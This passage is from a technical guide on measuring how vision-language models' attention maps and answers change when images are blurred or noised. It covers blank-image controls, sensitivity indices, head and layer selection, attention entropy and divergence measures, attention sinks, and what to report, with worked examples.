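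Gemma did slightly worse on POPE with a noisy image than with none. In Zhou and colleagues' figures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also did worse with a degraded image, scoring 34.1% under the strongest blur and 37.8% without an image. Each model must therefore have answered some questions correctly without an image but incorrectly with a degraded one, a group that the invented example left out. The damaged image may have misled the model on these questions, so an investigator should keep them in a separate group and not discard them with the answers that never needed the image.

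### Default answers

A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect anything in the image would also produce the RePOPE pattern. Every "no" given on the clean images would stay "no" under blur, every "yes" would become "no", and accuracy would approach 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Many of the unchanged answers could still have depended on the clean image. The one-in-128 calculation does not rule this out, because it assumes an independent guess at each level, while a default answer stays the same across levels.

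*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) suggests that a model can answer correctly without relying on the image. The study started with cases that MedGemma, Google's medical model, answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps, ending with a black image. Of the model's answers to 128 yes/no questions about radiology images, 37 stayed correct throughout the noise sequence, and 34 of those were "No". For photographs of skin lesions, the model chose option A for all 346 black images, so it was right whenever A was the correct diagnosis.

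A model's default answer can depend on the order of the options. With 120 clean radiology images, MedGemma answered "No" to 65.8% of the questions in the original order and "Yes" to 77.5% when Hao and Floresca reversed the options. An investigator can therefore run the blank-image control with the options in several orders and discard a question only if the model answers it correctly in most of them.

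Shuffling does less for questions with a plain yes or no and no lettered options. There the probabilities are more informative than the answer. Lan and colleagues used the margin

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

which is positive when the model favours "yes". Suppose $\Delta$ is −0.2 on a blank image and −4 on the clean one. The answer is "no" both times, but the image has turned a near tie into a firm preference, so the question belongs among those that depend on the image. In their experiments, hiding the object often shrank the margin while the answer stayed "yes".

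### Blurring only the evidence region

An answer can depend on the image without depending on the part that the question asks about. For example, a model might infer that an object is a baseball glove from the pitcher and the field around it. Such an answer can't show whether misplaced attention explains errors, because the model didn't rely on the evidence region.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* measures this reliance with a Visual Sensitivity Index, or VSI. One program finds the object named in the question and another traces its outline. A strong Gaussian blur then covers that area alone, and the index compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

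$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}(P \parallel P_\sigma) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{P_\sigma(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ with the clean image, and $P_\sigma(t)$ is its probability with the region blurred. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability before the blur to its probability after, weighted by $P(t)$. It is zero if the blur changes none of the probabilities, and large if the blur makes unlikely an answer that was likely with the clean image.

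Suppose the model gives "42" a probability of 90% and "47" the remaining 10%. If blurring the bus number changes this to 60% and 40%, the VSI is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. A change to 78% and 22% gives about 0.05, which is the study's cut-off for an insensitive sample. The 40% to 97% of samples below the cut-off can therefore include some whose probabilities shifted moderately. However, the top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of 83 such samples, depending on the model.

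For Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of 200 samples fell below the cut-off when the blur covered only the region, compared with 6% when it covered the whole image. Most answers therefore depended on the image, but many of them did not depend on the region that supposedly held the evidence. The surrounding scene may have been enough to answer the question, or the software may have outlined the wrong region, a particular risk with charts and diagrams.

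Lan and colleagues' masking results suggest that a model can infer an object from the surrounding scene. On POPE questions about objects that were present, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 99% of the time. It still did so 94% of the time after they blacked out the object's pixels, and 84% after they blacked out the whole box around the object. The box also covers the object's silhouette, which may reveal the object when only its pixels are blacked out.

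When a model gives the same answer after an image is degraded, there is always some doubt about whether that answer was reasonable. Changing the image so that the right answer changes removes most of that doubt. Lan and colleagues replaced an object in the image with an unrelated one, and six models still said the original was there in 27% to 63% of cases. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited copy with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 unedited pictures, and for 131 of those 138 it gave the same count for the edited copy.

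The models may have encoded the extra leg even when they wrongly answered with the familiar count. Among these errors, a probe on an intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50% in about half of the cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and in 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. This supports misreading inside the language model as a possible cause of errors, though again the evidence comes only from undamaged images.

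VSI scores agree only loosely between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, so an investigator should compute them for the model under study. The scores also don't measure error directly. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B made mistakes on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, it made more mistakes on the most sensitive fifth (25%) than on the least sensitive (15%).

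### Why confidence is a poor substitute

In three older models, stated confidence was not a reliable shortcut for finding answers that the image no longer supported. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100% for images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities. As accuracy fell, stated confidence stayed mostly between 80% and 100%. For example, GPT-4 Vision correctly saw a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, then reported with 95% confidence that there was nothing unusual in a noisy copy of the image.

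They measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The error rose as the images became more degraded, most clearly on hard questions. But the test sets had only 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. The analysis also left out refusals, which were more common on badly damaged images, so a model could look better calibrated by declining to answer.

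Token probabilities may separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, at least under mild damage. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two on 100 food photographs under six degradations, using AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). On clean images, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.92 with token probabilities and 0.49 with stated confidence, but it made only one error, so both figures depend on how that one answer ranked. Under severe glare, it made 13 errors, which allows a fairer comparison, and scored 0.91 with token probabilities and 0.69 with stated confidence. In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but average token probability fell by less than 6 points, and its AUROC was only 0.62.

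*MedQ-Deg* (2026) likewise reports medical models whose confidence stayed high as image quality and accuracy fell. Hao and Floresca gave MedGemma an option to abstain instead of asking it to state its confidence. When images were degraded enough that confident correct answers were no more common than a constant guess would produce, the model still chose a diagnosis or a yes/no answer in 16% (blurred retinal photographs) to 100% (skin lesions) of cases.

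Abstaining was not a reliable sign of missing evidence either. MedGemma abstained on every black retinal image with the options in their original order, but on none when Hao and Floresca moved the abstention option. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of very noisy images, but never when there was no image.

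## Extracting attention maps and comparing clean with degraded

One question about the bus yields thousands of attention maps. To compare the clean photograph with its blurred copy, an investigator has to reduce these maps to a few, using the same method for both images. Each method makes some results more likely than others, so it is best to choose one before comparing any maps.

### Two runs that differ only in the image

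The model processes each question once with the clean image and once with the degraded one. The prompt wording, answer order, input image size, numerical precision and decoding rule stay the same. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so removes random variation between the runs. Both runs should also produce the same number of image tokens so the maps share a grid.

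Many fast implementations of attention never store the weights, so extracting them may require a slower one. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) ran all its experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B in "eager" mode for this reason. Saving the weights from several text tokens, in all layers and heads, avoids another run when checking a different token or layer.

Both runs also need to be scored on the same answer. Suppose the model gives "42" a probability of 90% on the clean image, but on the blurred image it gives "47" 80% and "42" 15%. Scoring each run on the answer it produced gives a fall from 90% to 80%, as if blur had made the model only slightly less sure. Scoring both on "42" gives a fall from 90% to 15%. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) scores the same candidate answers, under the same prompt, at each of its four levels of degradation. In *Seen but Unsaid*, a study of matching points across two images,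 Zhang (2026) reads the probabilities of four answer letters from a single pass through the model, having first chosen an answer format in which nearly all the probability fell on those letters.

Numbers need extra care because some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) split 42 into "4" and "2", which gives 42 and 47 the same first answer token. The investigator then has to supply the "4" in both runs, score the second digit, and read the attention at that position too.

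### The token whose weights to read

There are three common choices, which suit different questions.

| Token | What its map favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The word that names the object ("bus") | How the model finds the object | Misses what the model reads there later |
| The last token of the prompt | What the model reads just before it answers | Misses information that has already moved into the question's tokens |
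| The answer tokens, averaged | Long answers and descriptions | Depends on what the model wrote, and how much |

An experiment by Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, shows the difference between the first two rows most clearly. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked which letter was inside a given shape, such as the star. They then copied in internal states from a run with a different strip and question, and inferred what each state contained from how the answer changed. At the word "star", heads in layers 15 to 21 matched the word to a panel. Copying the output of 16 of these heads changed the answer to the letter at the other run's panel position in 85.9% of cases, against at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. The colon at the end of the prompt carried the panel's location only from layer 23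 to layer 29, where the model used it to retrieve the letter.

These images were clean and synthetic, but the result suggests which attention weights to save for the bus example. Weights from the word "bus" in the middle layers would show whether blur disrupts the search, and weights from the last token in later layers would show whether it disrupts the reading. For questions about spatial relations, the last token is not enough by itself, since Salazar and colleagues found that most spatial information passes through the question's tokens.

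"Last token" can also mean different things. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the input text, which in its example is the full stop after a phrase. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed token that starts the answer. Chat models often insert several formatting tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer, so the two choices can give different maps.

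*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) averages attention over the answer tokens, which complicates comparisons between clean and degraded images. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in several models, attention on the image declines as an answer gets longer. If blur makes a model wordier, the average will fall for that reason alone. Feeding the clean answer into both runs removes the difference in length, but the model has to process words it might not have chosen for the blurred image. For descriptions, *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) uses only the first mention of each object, because a model can infer later mentions from the text it has already written.

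For short answers, the last token before the answer is a sensible default because its attention weights don't depend on what the model goes on to write.

### Layers

The layers that attend most to the image are not necessarily the ones that locate objects best. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and found that most of the attention went to text in layers 3 to 19 and to the image in layers 20 to 27. But the two heads that Kang and colleagues rank highest for locating objects in the same model are both in layer 14, and Zhang and colleagues also chose layer 14 for this model. The choice of token may explain part of the discrepancy, since the first study measured attention from generated words and the other two measured it from tokens at the end of the prompt.

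Averaging attention over all layers locates the relevant region reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues used attention maps to choose part of an image to enlarge, then gave the model the enlarged crop along with the original. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 55.2% using attention from one selected layer, and to 55.5% using the average over all layers. For InstructBLIP, an older model, the selected layer did slightly better than the average (45.4% against 44.4%).

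Averaging attention across layers is riskier when comparing clean with degraded images, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that, in the image classifiers it examined, the difference in attention entropy between original and blurred images changed sign from the early layers to the later ones. *DICA* (2026) reports that entropy also tends to fall with depth in LLaVA-1.5, even on undamaged images. Comparing layer 10 of one run with layer 20 of another therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of degradation. Plotting the difference between clean and degraded images at each layer avoids both problems.

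### Heads

Averaging over heads is simple and avoids having to justify a selection, but few heads locate anything. Kang and colleagues describe LLaVA-1.5-7B's average map as sparse and noisy, but the maps from just three of its heads were enough to draw boxes around objects described in text. This method scored 86.5% on the validation set of RefCOCO, a benchmark for that task, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes.

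Averaging across heads can hide a large change in one head. In an invented layer of 32 heads, one head puts 50% of its weight on the bus number and the other 31 each put 5% there, so the average is 6.4%. If blur cuts the one head's weight from 50% to 10%, the average falls only to 5.2%. Ordinary variation between photographs could easily mask a change that small, even though the head that located the number now puts little weight on it.

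Researchers select heads in several ways:

- Kang and colleagues first keep heads with a high share of attention on the image (at least 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B). Over 1,000 image–text pairs, they then count how often each head is among the ten with the most compact maps.
- Gandikota and Bau ask about each panel of a six-panel comic strip in turn and score a head by its average weight on the panel in question. Their top 100 of 1,152 heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28.
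- *Intervene-All-Paths* takes a head's attention inside the region of objects that are present, and subtracts its attention on the whole image for objects that are not.
- Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues rank heads by how much the answer changes when they replace a head's output.

Different selection criteria pick different heads. Gandikota and Bau compared their set with the set from Kang and colleagues' method and with a third set of heads that attend unusually strongly to the image. Only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three. When they forced their own 100 heads to attend to a chosen panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, more often than with either of the other sets. Gandikota and colleagues found that heads chosen by causal effect carried the location of the answer better than heads chosen by attention. A criterion that involves the output, or at least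 a change of question, is therefore better than one based on how sharp a single map looks.

Whatever the criterion, investigators should select heads using clean images from questions outside the comparison. If they pick the heads with the highest weight on the evidence region in the same images they compare, some heads will qualify by luck, and the weight of those heads will tend to be lower on the degraded copies even if the blur has no effect. Picking heads for their compact maps in those images similarly biases the comparison towards finding that degradation spreads attention out. Gandikota and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking heads on 200 pairs of runs, using another 100 to choose how many to keep, and reporting results on 500 more.

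### From tokens back to the image

The attention weights from one text token to the image tokens form a list, which the investigator has to arrange by the image tokens' positions. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* reshapes the list into the token grid and enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. The enlarged map is useful for display, but it contains no more information than the grid, so the measures below are better computed on the grid.

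For LLaVA-1.5, whose 576 image tokens match a grid of 24 by 24 patches, reshaping is all that is needed. Some older models, such as BLIP-2, have a connector that gathers information from the whole image into a fixed number of tokens, none of which has a place of its own. Zhang and colleagues handle these by multiplying two sets of weights:

$$A_j = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\beta_{tj}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the weight from the answer position to image token $t$, and $\beta_{tj}$ is the weight from that token to patch $j$ in the connector. Models that encode the full image and several enlarged crops of it add another complication. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) compared clean and noisy images in one such model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, using only the tokens of the full image. This keeps the grid simple but ignores any attention on the crops, where small text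 may be easiest to read.

An error in this step, such as swapping rows and columns, produces a map that looks plausible but is wrong. A simple check is to alter one patch of the image and see whether the expected token changes most. Zhang's study of matching points ran a patch-level perturbation test for each model family, and the mapping passed with a precision of 1.0.

The evidence region needs the same conversion, and if the bus number straddles two tokens, the region should include both. If the dataset has no boxes, software can find the region; *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* uses Grounding-DINO and SAM. The software should run only on the clean image, and both maps should use the region it finds, because blur could otherwise move the box. When the detector is not confident, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* blurs the whole image. Attention inside a region can't be measured without a reliable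 region, so these questions have to be excluded.

### The measures

Let $a_j$ be the weight from the chosen text token to image token $j$, for $n$ image tokens. The image attention share is

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j$$

which Li and colleagues call the visual attention ratio. The rest of the weight goes to text. A falling $S$ is what a shift towards the text would predict, but $S$ contains no information about where in the image the attention went. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, a chair that was in the photograph and a bowl that LLaVA had invented drew comparable amounts of image attention, in both cases concentrated on particular regions. For a model like Llama 3.2, with separate cross-attention layers for the image, $S$ is always 1 in those layers and so tells an investigator nothing.

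Dividing by $S$ gives a map that sums to 1, $p_j = a_j / S$. The share inside the evidence region $E$ is then

$$s_E = \sum_{j \in E} p_j$$

This is the most direct measure of misplaced attention. The absolute weight on the region is $S \times s_E$, so it can fall either because the model attends less to the image or because it attends to the wrong part. Reporting $S$ and $s_E$ separately distinguishes the two. However, $s_E$ depends on the size of the region and on the box being right. For example, if the bus also has its number on the side, attention there counts as a miss.

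Merlo and colleagues use a closely related measure, the attention on the target object divided by the attention on everything else. Because the surroundings are larger than the object, they did not expect the ratio to exceed 0.5, and without noise it averaged about 0.19. They therefore interpret only changes from that baseline. The ratio was lower in one of their two datasets, possibly because the target objects took up less of the image.

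Zhang and colleagues correct for size by comparing the evidence box with all boxes $B$ of the same size in the image:

$$R = \frac{A(E)}{\text{mean}_B\,A(B)}$$

$A(\cdot)$ is the total attention inside a box. $R = 1$ means that the evidence box gets no more attention than an average box, and at most $1/R$ of the boxes can get as much attention as the evidence box does. On clean TextVQA images, $R$ was clearly above 1 in most layers of the four models examined. But if a model attends most to the centre of every image and the evidence is usually near the centre, $R$ exceeds 1 regardless of the question. $R$ also cannot rise much when the evidence fills most of the image.

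Attention entropy measures how spread out the map is:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \ln p_j$$

With natural logarithms, $H$ is measured in nats. It is 0 if one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ if all $n$ tokens have the same weight, which is 5.55 for Gemma 3's 256 tokens. $e^H$ is more intuitive because it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same entropy. Entropy does not depend on which tokens have the weight, so a map focused on the wrong object can have the same entropy as one focused on the right object. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) reports that deep layers had lower entropy than middle layers, but their maps resembled those of the first layer. It interprets these maps as attention steered to incorrect regions.

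Entropy also depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after it is computed. If two heads each put all their weight on one token, but on different tokens, each has an entropy of 0, while their averaged map has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy of an averaged map can therefore rise because the heads became less focused or because their maps became less alike. Computing $H$ for each head separately distinguishes the two cases.

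The number of separate clusters depends on where the attended tokens lie relative to each other, but not on what they cover, so a single cluster on a shop sign counts the same as a single cluster on the bus. Mann and colleagues keep the tokens that make up the top 30% of the attention and count the groups that touch along an edge. Kang and colleagues keep every token above the mean and also join tokens that touch at a corner. They compute an entropy from the sizes of the groups, which they call spatial entropy. Mann and colleagues use the same name for the ordinary entropy $H$, so figures for "spatial entropy" from the two studies are not comparable. Any cluster count depends on the cut-off and the joining rule, although Mann and colleagues' results hardly changed when they used a different clustering method.

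The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the map changed overall. With $p$ for the clean map, $q$ for the degraded one and $m = (p+q)/2$ for their average,

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \parallel m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical maps to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for maps that do not overlap. Unlike the plain KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when one map has a zero. Li and colleagues use the same construction to measure disagreement among heads, comparing each head with the average head. The divergence does not measure how far attention moves, or whether it moves onto the evidence or off it. A shift to the neighbouring token counts the same as a jump to the far corner. Any change to the pixels will produce some divergence, so a harmless change, such as saving the clean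 image again at high JPEG quality, provides a useful baseline.

### Relative attention

Some image tokens draw a lot of attention whatever the question, including the outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues found on plain background. To reduce their influence, Zhang and colleagues divide the map for the question $q$ by the map for a generic instruction $q'$ on the same image $x$:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

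The division is token by token, and $q'$ is the instruction "Write a general description of the image." Dividing by the attention for $q'$ is meant to remove attention unrelated to the question. Suppose four patches get weights of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50 for the question about the bus number, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 for the generic instruction. The raw map peaks at the fourth patch. The relative map is 3, 1, 1 and 0.71, and it peaks at the first patch, the only one with more weight for the question than for the generic instruction.

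Relative attention is a set of ratios and no longer sums to 1, so the investigator has to rescale it before computing entropy or divergence. A patch that gets very little attention under the generic prompt can also have a very large ratio by chance. Finally, describing the image may require the same evidence as answering the question. If the bus dominates the photograph, both prompts draw attention to it, and the division removes some of the attention the measure is meant to reveal.

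*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports relative attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B for images with noise, blur, snow and fog. This measure divides a patch's attention weight for the question by its weight for a generic prompt on the same image, so degradation affects both weights. If a patch's weight for the question stays at 0.02 while its weight for the generic prompt falls from 0.02 to 0.01, its relative attention doubles.

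One solution is to report the two maps separately. Another is to divide both question maps by the generic map of the clean image. This fixes the denominator but leaves in any attention that the damage attracts regardless of the question, such as attention on a bright snowflake. If the two versions disagree, the change in relative attention comes at least partly from the generic map.

### Four patches

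A small example brings out how the measures differ. Take an image of two by two patches with the evidence in the first. The clean map is 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, and its entropy is

$$H = -(0.70\ln 0.70 + 3 \times 0.10\ln 0.10) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94 \text{ nats}$$

On the degraded image, the map is 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20. The same calculation gives an entropy of 1.33 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four patches. The effective number of patches attended to, $e^H$, rises from 2.6 to 3.8.

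The average map $m$ is 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15. The clean map's KL divergence from it is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.55) + 0.30\ln(0.10/0.15) = 0.047$, and the degraded map's is 0.045. The divergence between the two maps is the mean of these values, 0.046 nats.

Now suppose a different degradation gives 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10. The weights have the same values as in the clean map, but the largest is on the wrong patch.

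| Measure | Clean | Spread out | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Share inside the evidence region | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ratio to boxes of equal size | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Clusters (top 30% of attention) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divergence from the clean map (nats) | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 |

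By entropy, the third map is as good as the first, even though its attention has moved almost entirely off the evidence. The cluster count is the same for all three maps. The divergence does reflect the move, but 0.046 looks tiny for a change that removed nearly half of the attention on the evidence. This is one reason to report the divergence alongside the share of attention inside the region.

The image attention share is missing from the table because these weights already sum to 1. Leaving out that normalisation can produce a false result. Li and colleagues' entropy formula uses the weights without dividing by $S$. If the clean map above accounts for half of all attention, with text taking the rest, their formula gives an entropy of 0.82. If $S$ then falls to a quarter and the map keeps the same shape, the entropy drops to 0.58. Attention would seem more focused, even though the only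 change was that less of it went to the image.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to rebuild both maps and every number computed from them. That takes more detail than a heat map and a model name:

- the exact model version, the full prompt with any system message, the decoding rule, and the image size and number of image tokens
- the type of degradation with its numerical settings, and whether it came before or after resizing
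- the text token or tokens, the layers and the heads, with the method and the images used to select them
- whether the map shows weights alone or weights scaled by the values they carry, how it treats attention sinks, and the order of averaging and normalising
- the source of the evidence region and the rule for tokens that it only partly covers
- the formula for each measure, with its cut-offs and the base of its logarithm
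- the number of questions, how many dropped out and why, and the uncertainty of each clean–degraded difference

The base of the logarithm is easy to overlook. The clean map's entropy is 1.36 in bits (base 2), which a reader could confuse with the degraded map's 1.33 in nats (base e). The degradation settings matter just as much. Hao and Floresca list the noise level and blur width for each step of their severity scale and state that they degraded images at native resolution.

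Mann and colleagues release their prompts, code, data splits and random seeds, and compute 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples (repeated random draws from the same set of questions). In a comparison of clean and degraded images, each draw should keep each question's two runs together. Zhang fixed thresholds and decision criteria before each analysis and lists those the results did not meet. This is especially valuable here because, with over a thousand heads and several measures, some combination will show a difference by chance.

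The core of the report for an invented study of bus numbers could fit in a few lines: "We resized each image to 896 by 896 pixels, then made the degraded copy with Gaussian blur (σ = 6 pixels). We ran Gemma 3 4B with greedy decoding and 256 image tokens. We took the unscaled attention weights from the last prompt token, normalised them over the image tokens for each head, and averaged them over ten heads selected on 200 other clean questions. The evidence region includes every token that overlaps the hand-drawn box. We report entropy and divergence in nats for each layer, and mean paired differences over 400 questions with 95% bootstrap intervals."

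## Correcting for attention sinks and token counts

Some image tokens draw a lot of attention whatever the question. They can hide a change in the rest of the attention map or create a false one, and so can a change in the number of image tokens. An investigator has to correct for both before treating a difference between two maps as a change in where the model attends.

### What a visual sink is

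Su and colleagues note that the attention sink in language models is often the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also devised the head selection based on compact maps, found in *See What You Are Told* that image tokens can behave the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain image tokens, mostly in the background, received large attention weights at the same positions whether the word was "knife" or "cup".

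The vectors of these tokens had extreme values in two dimensions, numbers 1415 and 2533, the same two in which the prompt's first token has extreme values. Kang and colleagues turned this into a score:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}}|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}x_k^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $m$ is the number of entries in $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of sink dimensions, which depends on the language model. A token counts as a sink if $\phi \geq 20$, meaning that its value in at least one sink dimension is at least 20 times the vector's typical value.

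This threshold transfers poorly to other models. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, applied it to 25 models, and in 21 of them it marked 83% to 100% of all image tokens as sinks. They instead require the extreme value to be at least 1,000 times the median over all tokens in the layer. By this stricter test, only ten of the 25 models form such "spikes" on any clean photographs.

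Sinks can also be defined by attention alone. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, count an image token as a sink if it gets at least 100 times the uniform share of attention ($1/n$ for $n$ image tokens) and lies outside the object that the question is about.

### Removing sinks or moving their attention

Kang and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, and LLaVA's performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. They concluded that the attention on sinks is surplus and developed a method to redistribute it. The method selects heads that give most of their image attention to non-sink tokens, then moves 60% of the sinks' weight in those heads to the remaining image tokens, in proportion to their existing weights. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA and from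 3.3% to 9.3% on MMVP, but only from 78.5% to 78.6% on VQAv2. When they moved the weight in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three tests they used.

The method behind these gains also takes weight from sinks in the text, so the gains don't show that image sinks had been drawing attention away from the evidence. Zhang and colleagues moved only the weight on image sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention on the target object rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy stayed flat. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the second result gives some reason to doubt the misplaced-attention account, because extra weight on the evidence did not improve accuracy even on undamaged images.

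### Where sinks come from

Zhang and colleagues measured ten models on V\*, a set of high-resolution photographs, each with a question about a small object. Seven models had substantial sinks. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received between 24% (InternVL3.5-8B) and 81% (Gemma-4-E2B) of the in-image attention.

Whether sinks form seems to depend largely on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks receive 2% of in-image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Size matters too, since the share is 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B but 12% in the 2-billion-parameter version.

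According to Zhang and colleagues, an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the text sink, which attracts almost any query. They measure the alignment after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$:

$$\tilde{c}_j=\frac{\langle k_j-\bar{k},\;k_{t}-\bar{k}\rangle}{\lVert k_j-\bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_{t}-\bar{k}\rVert}$$

where $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$ and $k_t$ that of the text sink. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Ordinary image tokens were near 0. In the four sink-bearing models whose layers all attend to the full prompt, the median for sinks was 0.95 or higher. The score separated sinks from other image tokens with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven models, which vector length did not.

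Alignment with the text sink's key is also a cause of the high attention that image sinks receive. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text-sink direction from the image sinks' keys cut their share of in-image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share from almost nothing to 97%.

For the full edit, Zhang and colleagues moved each sink key's component along this direction to the median of all image keys and left queries and values unchanged. In the four full-attention models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Attention to the target hardly changed, and accuracy moved by at most 3 points. The most-attended image token had never been on the target before the edit, but once the sinks no longer outranked the target, it was there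 in 16% to 72% of images.

The answers survive because the sinks contribute so little to the attention output. In these four models, the sinks held 29% to 77% of in-image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that separator tokens in BERT also receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output.

Some models do use their sinks. In most layers of Gemma-4, each token attends only to a sliding window of preceding tokens, so the question may be too far from the text sink to reach it. Image tokens act as sinks instead, but their values are of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers. Editing them changed the model's output without clearing the attention map. Pixtral-12B is harder to classify because its sinks may matter for descriptions but not for one-letter answers. Zhang and colleagues' edit left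 97% of its multiple-choice answers unchanged. But when Ngnawé and colleagues suppressed its spikes by another method, only 13% of its captions stayed the same, compared with 63% after they removed a random direction.

### High-norm tokens from the encoder

The vision encoder also produces outliers, the abnormally large vectors that Darcet and colleagues found in plain background areas. They added register tokens, which belong to no image patch, so that the encoder could store information about the whole image there instead. They trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with and without registers, and the attention maps were much cleaner with them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the outliers without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

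Encoder outliers and language-model sinks both tend to lie on the image background, but they form at different stages of the model. An outlier's vector is already large when it enters the language model. The sinks that Ngnawé and colleagues study enter with vectors of ordinary size that grow abruptly later, at the sixteenth block in their Qwen3-VL-8B example. Measuring the size of each token's vector as it enters the language model therefore separates the two kinds.

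The difference matters because encoder outliers can hold useful content. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) treats them as carrying high-level information about the image, which fits Darcet and colleagues' finding that a single outlier was often enough to identify an aircraft. Attention weight on such a token may mean that the model is using the image, but not the patch at the token's position. Leaving these tokens out of a map of locations is reasonable, but their weight should still count towards the image attention share.

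Outlier tokens in an encoder are easy to find when there is a clear gap in vector length. In encoders based on CLIP, a common image-text model, *To Sink or Not to Sink* reports that lengths drop from three digits, such as 178, to two, such as 48. Cut-offs from 80 to 120 gave nearly the same benchmark scores. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead labels the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. This makes models comparable, but it labels tokens as outliers even in an encoder with no distinct group of them.

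### Four patches and a sink

The earlier example had four patches, with the evidence in the first. Adding a sink to that example gives the first two rows below. The third row shows what would happen if only the sink had weakened.

| Image | Sink | Evidence | Each of three others | Evidence share without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Degraded | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
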